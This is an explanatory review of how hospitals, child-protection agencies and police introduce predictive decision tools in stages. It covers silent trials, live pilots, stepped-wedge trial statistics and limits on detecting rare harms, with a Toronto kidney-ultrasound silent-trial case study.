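# Phased adoption of AI in healthcare, child welfare and policing: what shadow trials, pilots and stepped rollouts have shown

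## Phased adoption and the ways a decision tool can do harm

Phased adoption means introducing a new tool in steps, with a check between one step and the next. Hospitals, child-protection agencies, benefits offices and police forces use it for software that helps their staff make decisions about people. Much of this software produces a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of some outcome, such as a patient's collapse or a child's removal from home. Some tools issue an alert when the score passes a set level. Facial recognition software instead compares a face on camera with a list of wanted people and reports likely matches.

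A tool that did well on old records may still do badly once staff start to rely on it, and a phased rollout limits how many people it can hurt before managers find out. But if the tool works, everyone still waiting for it goes without the benefit. The case for phasing therefore depends on whether the early steps catch harms that an immediate full launch would have let through.

### The usual order of stages

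Developers begin by running the tool on past cases whose outcomes they already know and counting how often it was right. This is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk, but it can make a tool look better than it is. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Hospital records often include both the time a nurse measured a pulse or temperature and the time the reading entered the system. A test that uses the measurement time lets the model use readings that the live system would not yet have had. In another project, the team set out to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant, then realised that every transplant recipient had first joined a waiting list, so staff would already have known the answer. The team changed the target to death or joining the list.

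Shadow mode, which many hospitals call a silent trial, comes next. The tool runs on live cases, but decision-makers cannot see its output. In a live pilot, staff use the tool in real decisions, at limited scale or for a limited time. Controlled expansion then brings the tool to more wards, offices or districts in stages, sometimes in random order so that evaluators can compare places that have it with places still waiting. Monitoring continues for as long as anyone uses the tool. The Toronto team's software, for example, checks every night whether the past month's inputs and predictions have drifted from those in the development data.

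Duke Health, a hospital network in North Carolina, has written this order into its rules. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) describe the four stages in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*: model development, silent evaluation, a small live deployment that compares the tool with existing practice, and general deployment with regular checks. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) report in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* that Duke had 52 models under this kind of oversight by 2022. They also warn that models in clinical use frequently lack any monitoring plan.

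The names of the stages vary from place to place. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) consulted 151 experts from 18 countries for *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* and noted that the field had no commonly agreed terms for them. The names matter less than the decision gate, the point between stages at which someone applies set criteria and decides whether to stop, repair or expand. Without a gate, a pilot is only the start of adoption. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review from November 2026, makes expansion conditional on evidence of safety, benefit and fit with the work, as specified in advance.

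### How far the comparison with drug trials holds

Medicine already tests drugs in stages. The drug figures below come from *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The last column adapts a comparison from *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020).

| Drug phase | People | Length | Drugs that move on | Closest step for a decision tool |
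|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | Setting the alert threshold, trying the screen on mock cases |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Live pilot with the intended users |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% | Controlled expansion, ideally as a randomised trial |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | | Monitoring |

Multiplied together, those shares leave six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1. By law, a company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell a drug. Decision tools face nothing so strict, even in medicine. The August 2026 paper *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* also reports that current rules do not require prospective, registered trials of patient outcomes across varied sites.

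The size of a study also means something different for an algorithm than for a drug. A phase 3 drug trial exposes more people to the drug than a phase 2 trial, so it can reveal rarer side effects. An algorithm may have processed millions of old records without a single live use, which is why *From scanner to scalpel*, a 2026 proposal for staged testing in radiology and neurosurgery, does not define its stages by patient numbers. Software has one advantage over drugs, which is that shadow mode more or less lets researchers see what a tool would have done without it affecting anyone.

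The comparison fails more seriously because software changes after approval. A pill sold in its tenth year should match the pill in the trial, but developers retrain models, vendors ship new versions, and the surrounding data shift even if nobody touches the code. The FDA addresses this for medical devices through change plans agreed in advance. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will test them and what effect it expects. The agency issued the current version of its guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The FDA has no authority over child-protection scores or police watchlists.

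The definition of an illness can change during a trial. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that international guidelines redefined in 2016. A trial of a sepsis alert that ran across that date would have started with one definition of a true case and finished with another. Freezing the software during a trial keeps the result interpretable, but the result may then describe a version that nobody uses any more. The experts whom Vasey and colleagues consulted disagreed about changing a tool during an evaluation. Their guideline describes open, well-documented changes as useful in small early studies, which do not yet try to prove effectiveness, but questionable in large comparative trials unless the protocol provides for them.

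A decision tool also works only through the people who use it. A drug acts chemically once a patient has taken it, but an alert does nothing until a nurse reads it, believes it and finds a doctor. Park and colleagues conclude that evaluations should compare staff with the tool to staff without it, rather than staff to the model alone. Fosset and colleagues note that a tool can stay accurate but stop helping if staff rearrange their work so that alerts no longer lead to action. An evaluation's result applies to a particular version of the tool, used by particular staff in a particular place, so managers who extend it to another hospital are making a guess, though perhaps a good one.

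### Three decisions that recur

Hospital wards use alert tools to help staff notice when a patient is getting worse. The tool calculates a score from pulse, blood pressure and test results as staff enter them, and prompts a review when the score crosses a threshold. A patient the tool misses may die. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of staff time, but a great many of them make staff less attentive to the alerts. Ward alerts are comparatively easy to check because it usually becomes clear within hours or days whether the patient was getting worse.

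A child-protection team receives a report from a teacher or a neighbour and must decide whether to investigate. Wrongly dismissing the report leaves a child in danger, while wrongly investigating it puts an innocent family through an inquiry that the parents know could lead to their children's removal. A risk score for this decision typically draws on the family's history with public agencies, and poor families tend to have more of that history. Agencies have no reliable record of abuse itself, so developers often train the score to predict a later official act, such as removal from home, which depends partly on the agency's own decisions.

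Police use tools to forecast where crime will occur and to identify people. A commander may send patrols to the streets with the most predicted crime. An officer who receives a facial recognition match has perhaps a few seconds to decide whether to stop a passer-by. A passer-by stopped because of a false match gets no benefit from the encounter, whereas a patient wrongly flagged by a ward alert at least gets an extra look from a doctor.

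### Measuring error

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from two groups, A and B. Of these people, 40 are true cases, such as patients who will deteriorate. All the numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| True cases flagged | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| True cases missed | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Non-cases wrongly flagged | 56 | 40 | 96 |
| Non-cases left unflagged | 714 | 150 | 864 |
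| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Specificity | 93% | 79% | 90% |
| False positive share | 7% | 20% | 9.6% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 30 of 40. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 864 of 960, or 90%. The false positive share is the share of everyone in the group that the tool wrongly flags, here 96 of 1,000. (The better-known false positive rate divides by non-cases only, 96 of 960, or 10%.) When true cases are rare, most flags are wrong even from a fairly good tool. In this example, only 30 of the 126 flags are right.

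The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank people, regardless of the threshold chosen. Pairing each of the 40 true cases with each of the 960 non-cases gives 38,400 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the true case has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the tool ranked 32,640 of the pairs correctly. The table isn't enough to calculate the AUROC because it records only who scored above or below the threshold.

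Developers often quote a model's AUROC, but the alert threshold determines how many alerts staff receive and how many cases they miss. Yan and colleagues show their clinicians an illustrative project with 930 cases over ten months, 205 of them true. A strict threshold produces 72 alerts, of which 39 are right, and misses 166 true cases. A looser one produces 494 alerts, of which 154 are right, and misses 51. The model and its AUROC are the same in both cases. If each alert for a high risk of death calls in a palliative care specialist and the hospital has few of them, the clinicians may prefer the strict threshold, even though it misses more patients, because the specialists could not respond to the looser one's 49 or so alerts a month.

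### Five kinds of harm

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) sorts the dangers of clinical AI by whether they are expected in the short, medium or longer term. For judging stages of adoption, sorting harms by where they arise between the data and the person affected is more useful. The five kinds are technical failure on live data, unequal error across groups, bad human response to the output, harm caused by the action that follows, and effects that appear only at scale or over time. One incident can involve several of them.

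Technical failure on live data means that the tool produces worse output in service than in testing. The most common cause is dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Challen and colleagues cite a system for reading eye scans that worked well on images from one make of scanner but not on images from another. A model affected by dataset shift may keep giving predictions with no warning that anything is wrong, and can report a low risk when a test result is missing.

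A tool can also work well on average and badly for some people. In the invented table, group B has a false positive share of 20%, nearly three times that of group A, and the tool also misses more of group B's true cases. The overall false positive share, 9.6%, almost completely hides this difference. Developers have proposed many remedies, but Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of them and found that none had tested its remedy in live care. The Toronto hospital can break down its models' errors by sex, age group, language and neighbourhood income, but not by race or ethnicity, because its records do not include them.

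A tool can also do harm through how people respond to its output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Challen and colleagues report that the effect seems strongest when the tool advises that a case is normal, and that staff are least likely to catch an error when the tool has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. People may also ignore a tool, as when a nurse who has seen three false alarms for every real one stops looking at the alerts. *When Silence Signals Safety*, a 2026 editorial on prescription checks, warns that pharmacists may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct.

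The action that follows a tool's output can cause harm even when neither the tool nor its user makes a mistake, and accuracy figures don't measure that harm. A nurse may respond sensibly to a correct flag, and the treatment may still have side effects. An investigation can frighten a family and find nothing, and a police stop can turn violent. The response may also use up scarce resources, harming a patient further down the list whom the tool never scored as urgent.

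Some effects appear only at scale or over time. Challen and colleagues describe a model for predicting kidney injury whose false positives rose over the years as the condition became less common. Tools can also alter the data that people later use to judge or retrain them. If a sepsis alert prompts early treatment and the patient recovers, the record shows a high-risk patient who did well, and Fosset and colleagues warn that a model retrained on such records may learn to rate similar patients as safe. Yan and colleagues call the same problem in monitoring an open research question, since a successful rescue looks like a false alarm. In policing, acting on a prediction can instead raise the recorded risk, because patrols go where recorded crime is high and officers record more crime where they patrol. Staff may also lose skills over time, but there is little evidence on this. *Human-AI Collaboration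 in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that few studies raised the issue and none had followed it systematically over time.

### When a stage has surfaced a harm

A stage has surfaced a harm if people found the harm through that stage before full rollout, while the finding could still change the decision to stop, repair or expand, whether or not it did. If a hospital learns from a pilot that an alert misses half the patients on one ward and buys the system anyway, the pilot still surfaced the harm, and the failure occurred at the decision gate.

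An audit that finds unequal error rates a year after every office has the tool is valuable, but it does not meet the test, because no earlier stage revealed the problem. A harm that was recorded in the pilot's logs, but not counted until a journalist or an academic did so after the launch, does not meet it either. Even a finding made before the launch does not count if the agency had already committed itself and nobody had the power to delay.

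## What each stage can detect in principle

A stage cannot reveal a harm that does not occur during it, however carefully people look. The number of cases is therefore the first limit on what a shadow run or a pilot can detect.

### Rare harms and the number of cases

Suppose a tool harms a share p of the people it assesses, and staff review n cases. Each case has a chance of 1 − p of being free of harm. If harms occur independently of each other, the chance that all n cases are free of harm is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one is

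1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm affects 1 person in 1,000, a pilot of 100 cases has a 9.5% chance of including at least one instance of it. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 cases and to 95% with about 3,000.

Reviewers who find no harms in n cases can estimate how high the true rate of harm, p, could be. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which they would have a 5% chance of finding none. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 cases. After 300 cases without a harm, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

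Trials are much less able to detect harms in small groups. In a trial of 4,700 people, a subgroup of 4%, perhaps the speakers of one minority language, has 188 members. Reviewers also miss some harms. If they recognise only a share s of them, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − sp)^n and the upper bound on the harm rate rises to 3/(sn).

| Cases reviewed | Share of harms that reviewers catch | Chance of finding a harm of 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound if they find none |
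|---|---|---|---|
| 4,700 (everyone) | All | 99% | 0.06% |
| 4,700 | Half | 90% | 0.13% |
| 4,700 | One in five | 61% | 0.32% |
| 188 (subgroup) | All | 17% | 1.6% |
| 188 | Half | 9% | 3.2% |
| 188 | One in five | 4% | 8% |

A trial that is almost certain to detect a harm affecting 1 in 1,000 people overall could easily miss one affecting 16 in 1,000 members of the subgroup if reviewers are poor at spotting it. Even with perfect reviewers, the trial would need about 75,000 people to have a 95% chance of finding a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 members of the subgroup. Only cases handled with the tool count, and in a standard stepped-wedge trial about half the people pass through before their ward or office has switched to it. That would leave 94 members of the subgroup, so the trial could at best rule out harm rates above 3.2%.

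The formula overstates what a pilot can detect when harms cluster. A broken data feed may affect every patient on one ward for a night and nobody elsewhere. A pilot on other wards would miss it, however many patients the pilot included.

It also assumes that a reviewer can recognise the harm from a single case. Often nobody can, because patients on hospital wards die with or without an alert system. Evaluators then have to compare rates, which takes far more patients. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a trial of an alert in four South Korean hospitals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cardiac arrests from 6.7% to 4.0% of high-risk patients, the trial needed 7,002 high-risk patients, which meant enrolling nearly 73,000 patients in all.

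### What shadow mode measures

In shadow mode the tool does not affect outcomes, so evaluators can compare each prediction with what happened under existing care. For many tools this is the right comparison. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, give the example of TREWS, a sepsis alert that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock if staff provide only standard care, as they do during a shadow run.

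Existing care affects a tool's measured accuracy even in shadow mode, when staff can't see its flags. If a nurse notices a deteriorating patient without the tool's help and the treatment works, the tool's flag for that patient counts as a false alarm. Shadow mode therefore measures how well a tool identifies patients who will do badly despite current care, and the same tool may score worse at a hospital with excellent nurses than at one with poor nurses.

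A shadow run also tests the technical setup. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for silent trials in pathology, lists operational reliability, data availability and whether a prediction arrives in time for someone to act on it. Evaluators can also count how many alerts a ward would have received each day, but they cannot find out how staff would have responded. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review from November 2026, says that silent use can suggest hypotheses about workflow but cannot directly establish a reduction in workload or reporting time.

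A trial that hides the tool's output from staff also cannot measure automation bias. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a study in Britain's National Health Service, reports that radiologists did not see the tool's output and notes that this removed the risk of automation bias.

Measuring how staff respond requires a live pilot. Small numbers are less of a problem here because many of the mistakes staff make are common. If staff mishandle one alert in ten, a pilot with 30 alerts has a 96% chance of including at least one mistake, though someone has to watch closely enough to notice it.

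### Why accuracy misleads once staff act on alerts

The invented tool described earlier flagged 30 of 40 true cases among 1,000 people and raised 96 false alarms. If those figures came from a shadow run, the hospital might then switch the alerts on, treat everyone flagged and prevent half of the 30 from deteriorating. Its records would then show 25 cases of deterioration, of which the tool had flagged 15. The tool's measured sensitivity would fall from 75% to 60%, and the share of flags that appear correct would fall from 24% to 12%. If the treatment prevented all 30 from deteriorating, the measured sensitivity would be zero.

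Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models that lead to the most effective treatment may have the worst accuracy figures, and that clinicians who see those figures may stop trusting a tool that is saving lives.

The opposite error is also possible. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from the speed of tumour growth, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

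Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. While everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 patients in the slow-growing group and 50 in the fast-growing group survive for six months. A model that ranks the slow-growing group as more likely to survive has an AUROC of 0.60. After the change, 70 patients in the slow-growing group still survive, but only 30 in the fast-growing group do. Twenty more patients have died within six months, yet the AUROC has risen to 0.70, so a manager who watched only the AUROC would conclude that the launch had gone well.

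van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting, where the old policy treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. Good accuracy after launch can accompany either benefit or harm there, depending on the old policy and on whether staff treat the patients with the best or the worst outlook. Real hospitals are messier, but that gives no reason to think accuracy becomes a better guide in them.

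Feng and colleagues explain why monitoring a tool only on patients who received no extra treatment can fail. Untreated patients are mostly those with low scores, and the mix changes as staff come to trust the alerts more or less, so the monitor may raise false alarms or detect a real decline too late. They instead check whether the frequency of bad outcomes has changed at each level of predicted risk. This works if the decision to treat depends only on the score and other recorded facts, or if the unrecorded reasons for treating people bias the data by the same amount throughout. They tried the method on a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery, and it raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic about a version that was not updated.

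None of this monitoring measures whether patients are better off. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) recommends measuring this with a randomised trial in which the alerts are active for one group and suppressed for the other. The evaluators then compare how many people in each group came to harm, which does not rely on the accuracy figures that treatment has distorted.

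### The stepped-wedge model

Alerts are hard to randomise by patient, because a nurse who learns from one patient's alert will apply the lesson to the next patient. Evaluators therefore often randomise whole clusters, such as wards, hospitals or police districts. In a parallel cluster trial, half the clusters get the tool and the other half go without it during the same months. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster starts without the tool, and the clusters then get it in random order until all have it.

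Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, set out the usual statistical model, which the statisticians Hussey and Hughes proposed in 2007. In words, it is

outcome = period effect + tool effect + cluster effect + noise

and in symbols, for person l in cluster i during period j,

Y_ijl = β_j + θX_ij + u_i + e_ijl

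The period effect β_j covers anything that affected all clusters in period j, such as a flu season or a new national guideline. X_ij equals 1 if cluster i has the tool in period j and 0 if not, so θ is the tool's effect. The cluster effect u_i covers lasting differences between clusters, and e_ijl covers everything specific to the individual.

The intracluster correlation measures how alike people in the same cluster are. It is the variance between clusters as a share of the total variance:

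ρ = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²)

The intracluster correlation measures how similar outcomes are among patients in the same cluster, such as a ward or hospital. At 0, patients on the same ward are no more alike than patients on different wards, and at 1 they all have the same outcome. Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. Kim and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.01 and 350 high-risk patients per hospital in each period. For a comparison between hospitals within a single period, the standard correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (350 − 1) × 0.01, or 4.49, so 350 patients provide about as much information as 78 independent ones. Adding hospitals continues to help after adding patients at the same hospital has stopped helping much.

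The period effect in a stepped-wedge trial accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, so they are not attributed to the tool. In this invented example, the figures are deaths per 1,000 patients on three wards. The tool has no effect, but deaths fall by 4 per 1,000 each period because the hospital has improved its infection control.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
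| Ward A | 40 | 36 (tool) | 32 (tool) | 28 (tool) |
| Ward B | 44 | 40 | 36 (tool) | 32 (tool) |
| Ward C | 36 | 32 | 28 | 24 (tool) |

Ward A averaged 40 deaths per 1,000 before the tool and 32 with it. Ward B went from 42 to 34, and ward C from 32 to 24. The rate fell by 8 in all three wards, but this does not settle whether the tool caused the drop.

The adjustment compares wards within the same stretch of time. Between periods 1 and 2, deaths fell by 4 on ward A as it received the tool, but they also fell by 4 on each of wards B and C, which were still waiting. When ward B switched, deaths again fell by 4 on both ward B and ward C. The model fits every number in the table with period effects of 0, −4, −8 and −12, a fixed level for each ward, and a tool effect of zero.

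In one trial that Hemming and colleagues examined, adjusting for time reversed the direction of the estimated effect. Ten midwifery teams in two hospitals were trained, in random order, to encourage membrane sweeping, a procedure that can reduce the need to induce labour. The share of women who had the procedure was 44.3% before training and 46.4% after, and the odds ratio was 1.11, slightly in favour of training. But the procedure was already becoming more common among teams that had not yet been trained. When the model accounted for time period, the odds ratio was 0.78, against training. Neither figure was statistically significant, so the trial didn't show that training backfired, but the apparent benefit depended on leaving time out of the analysis. Of 32 published stepped-wedge trials that Hemming and colleagues reviewed, only 17 clearly adjusted for time in their main result.

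A weakness of the adjustment is that the basic model assumes the same time trend in every cluster. If infection control had improved on ward A alone, the estimate of the tool's effect would have included some of that improvement. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, consider the assumption doubtful for a trial with a few clusters in each of several countries. Randomising many clusters reduces the problem because differences in trend then tend to cancel out.

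### Contamination between clusters

Contamination occurs when people who should be without the tool are exposed to it, or the reverse. Doctors who rotate between wards may carry new habits to a ward that is still waiting. Hemming and Taljaard also describe contamination within a single cluster over time. Staff may begin the new practice before their start date or continue the old one after it, and a patient who stays for weeks may be there both before and after the switch.

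When a tool affects patients at sites still waiting to adopt it, the measured effect usually shrinks. If a tool prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients and a quarter of the waiting patients already benefit from it, the trial will find an effect of only 7.5 per 1,000. A harmful effect would shrink in the same proportion, which is more worrying in a trial meant to catch harm. The bias can also make a tool look better than it is, for example if alerts on one ward draw the hospital's emergency team away from a waiting ward, whose patients then do worse.

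Kim and colleagues used whole hospitals as clusters so that doctors moving between wards would not cross from one condition to the other. Staff could not see the scores before the switch. The main analysis excludes patients whose stay spanned both conditions and those admitted during a seven-day gap at each changeover, seven days being the average length of a ward stay. That gap helps account for patients already in hospital at the changeover, but it would be too short for a team that needs two months to learn how to use the alerts.

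### Effects that grow or fade

The basic model also assumes that the tool has its full effect immediately and that the effect stays constant. This is probably not true of alerts, because staff may take months to learn which ones deserve attention, or may respond eagerly at first and then tire of them.

In the example above, no ward is still waiting when ward C switches in period 4, so the model can compare it only with wards A and B, which already have the tool. If the tool's benefit on those wards is still growing, the model counts part of that growth as time trend and subtracts it from the estimate. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the usual estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each length of exposure. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative, and the weight on the longest exposure is negative whenever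 clusters differ at all.

Their formula gives the weights below for a trial in which four equal groups of clusters switch over five periods and the correlation between a cluster's averages in different periods is 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 is ordinary; an intracluster correlation of 0.05 with 50 people per period gives 0.72. The effects, in deaths prevented per 1,000, are invented.

| Periods with the tool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | True average | Usual estimate |
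|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.15 | | |
| Staff gradually learn | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4.5 | −1.2 |
| Staff tire of alerts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 10.7 |

A tool that never hurts anyone and ends up preventing 10 deaths per 1,000 appears to cause deaths, while one that has stopped working by the fourth period appears more effective than it was even in its first. The second error seems more dangerous for phased adoption, because it would encourage managers to expand a tool just as its benefit ran out. The South Korean trial has this layout, with four hospitals and five periods, and its main analysis treats the tool's effect as constant. Its outcome is yes-or-no, so these exact weights would not apply, but the concern still does. The protocol does include a separate analysis of how quickly staff respond over time.

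Different rollout schedules also produce different weights. *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects in Stepped-Wedge Trials with Administratively Censored Outcomes* (2026) warns that two trials of the same intervention may therefore estimate different quantities.

Statisticians can instead estimate a separate effect for each length of exposure and average them, as *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) describes. This makes the estimate less precise. *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (Halkiewicz and Alexeev, 2026) cites work by Kenny's group which found that keeping the same statistical power commonly takes 1.5 to 3 times as many people. Evaluators also cannot safely test for a changing effect first and use the simple model if they find none. In a tuberculosis trial that Halkiewicz and Alexeev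 re-examined, such a test had only a 37% chance of detecting variation large enough to ruin the result.

### Stepped wedge or parallel trial

Given these difficulties, some methodologists think researchers choose the stepped wedge too readily. The case for it goes back at least to *The stepped wedge trial design*, in which Brown and Lilford (2006) saw it as suited to interventions that people expect to do more good than harm, or that an organisation cannot deliver everywhere at once. In *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015) list the usual arguments for the design as convenience, fairness to the clusters and greater willingness to take part, and ask whether these benefits are real.

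Fairness is the weakest reason for choosing a stepped wedge. Schoene, Roessler and colleagues (2025), in *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions*, chose the design for software that looks for possible brain death in intensive care, partly so that none of the 19 German hospitals in the trial would go without it. Hemming and Taljaard object to this kind of argument because a stepped wedge still makes many clusters wait, which is wrong if the intervention is already known to work. If it isn't, they argue, some clusters can acceptably go without it until the trial ends. A parallel trial can also promise the tool to the waiting half afterwards, if it proves effective.

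Practical constraints are a better argument for a stepped rollout, because an agency with one training team cannot launch in 20 offices on the same day. But Hemming and Taljaard note that a parallel trial can also proceed in batches, with some offices in each batch getting the tool and others serving as controls. They consider this infeasible only when the agency can manage no more than a couple of offices at a time.

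Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, defend the design on narrower grounds. They advise caution about using it when the main aim is to find out whether something works. But when an organisation has already decided to introduce an intervention in phases, they consider randomising the order a valid choice that usually gives much stronger evidence than an observational study. The German hospitals already planned to install the software, so they were in that position. Hemming and Taljaard largely agree, but add that managers who will accept a random order might also accept a parallel trial if asked.

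Either a stepped wedge or a parallel trial can need the smaller sample. A stepped wedge may need fewer clusters when clusters are large and differ a lot from each other, because each cluster serves partly as its own control. With only a handful of hospitals available, a parallel trial may be unable to reach adequate power. But the stepped wedge's advantage relies on before-and-after comparisons, so it depends on estimating the time trend correctly. Hargreaves and colleagues recall that during the planning of Ebola vaccine trials, opponents of a stepped wedge objected that infection rates and people's precautions were both changing too fast.

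A further objection to a complete stepped wedge, when the tool might do harm, is that it ends with every site using the tool, usually before anyone has analysed the main result. All four South Korean hospitals had switched by March 2026, and Kim and colleagues expect their first results in 2027. They arranged three interim reviews by an independent board, timed to the second, third and fourth switches. The trigger for concern is a cardiac arrest rate more than 50% higher than in the same months of earlier years. A smaller rise could pass every review, and time trends could distort the comparison with earlier years.

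As a compromise, Halkiewicz and Alexeev propose keeping some clusters on a waiting list until the trial is over. In their calculations for 24 clusters and five periods, holding back four clusters cut the variance of the more flexible analysis from 2.27 to 1.52 times that of the usual one. It would also leave four places where managers could still decide against the tool. The debate has mostly overlooked another possibility, which is that software can be withdrawn. Hemming and Taljaard restrict their argument to interventions that are hard to withdraw, and say that many other designs are available if withdrawal is possible. A hospital can switch an alert off in an afternoon, though its staff will keep whatever habits they have learned from it.

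## Shadow-mode trials in hospitals

In August 2020 the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto began a silent trial of a model that reads kidney ultrasound images. The patients, most of them infants, had hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine drains poorly. In some children the swelling goes away by itself, while others have an obstruction and need surgery. To find out which, doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may also order a scan that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter. The developers wanted the model to identify from the first images which children would need surgery, so that the others could avoid some of these tests.

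### A model that flagged every kidney

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model whose developers had images of 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients, counting a kidney again each time a child came back for a scan. On a random fifth of these images, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

The silent trial ran until December and covered 523 kidneys from 150 patients. Doctors treated the children as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit. The model flagged all 523 kidneys, although only 136 were obstructed. Its AUROC was 0.50, with a confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that almost every kidney got the same score.

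The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks, compared with 61 in the original data. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42%, compared with 36%). The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and normalisation.

The team first added age and kidney side to the model as inputs, which changed almost nothing. Setting all the values of one of these inputs to zero helped slightly, but the model still flagged more than 99% of the kidneys without an obstruction.

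The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail, and the new ones were PNG files, which keep it. Putting the new images through the original preparation steps did not help. When the team also saved the prepared images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC jumped to about 0.85.

| Version of the model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
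|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Past images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Age blanked out | First silent trial | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Side blanked out | First silent trial | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Re-saved as JPEG, images only | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Re-saved as JPEG, with age and side | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
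| Retrained, images only | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |
| Retrained, with age and side | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

Age and side were plausible explanations because both differences were statistically significant, but a team that stopped investigating there would still have had a model that didn't work.

Kwong and colleagues had tried several fixes on the same 523 kidneys, so a good result on those kidneys might have been partly luck. They therefore retrained the model on the original and new images together and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92, as good as in the original test.

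Specificity never returned to 69%. Of the 636 unobstructed kidneys in the second trial, the version with age and side wrongly flagged about 293, rather than the roughly 197 expected at the original specificity. About four in five of its flags were wrong. Some of the extra false alarms probably came from the threshold, which the team had set to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because missing an obstruction is particularly harmful. The model caught 97%, so a stricter threshold might have reduced false alarms and still met the target.

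The first failure was so complete that much less than five months of data would have revealed it. If the model had kept its original specificity, the chance of it flagging ten unobstructed kidneys in a row would have been about 1 in 120,000, treating each kidney as independent. Doctors using it live would probably have become suspicious within days too. Smaller drops in performance are harder to notice in use.

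### Smaller losses of accuracy

Researchers at Stanford Health Care in California used software called DEPLOYR to connect 12 models to the hospital's records, and ran them silently for five weeks in early 2023. When a doctor signed an order for a blood test, each model predicted whether one of the results would be abnormal. The long-term aim was to discourage tests whose results doctors could have guessed. The paper, *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023), reports that all 12 models had a lower AUROC on live cases than on past ones. TheAUROC fell by about 0.05 on average, ranging from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium.

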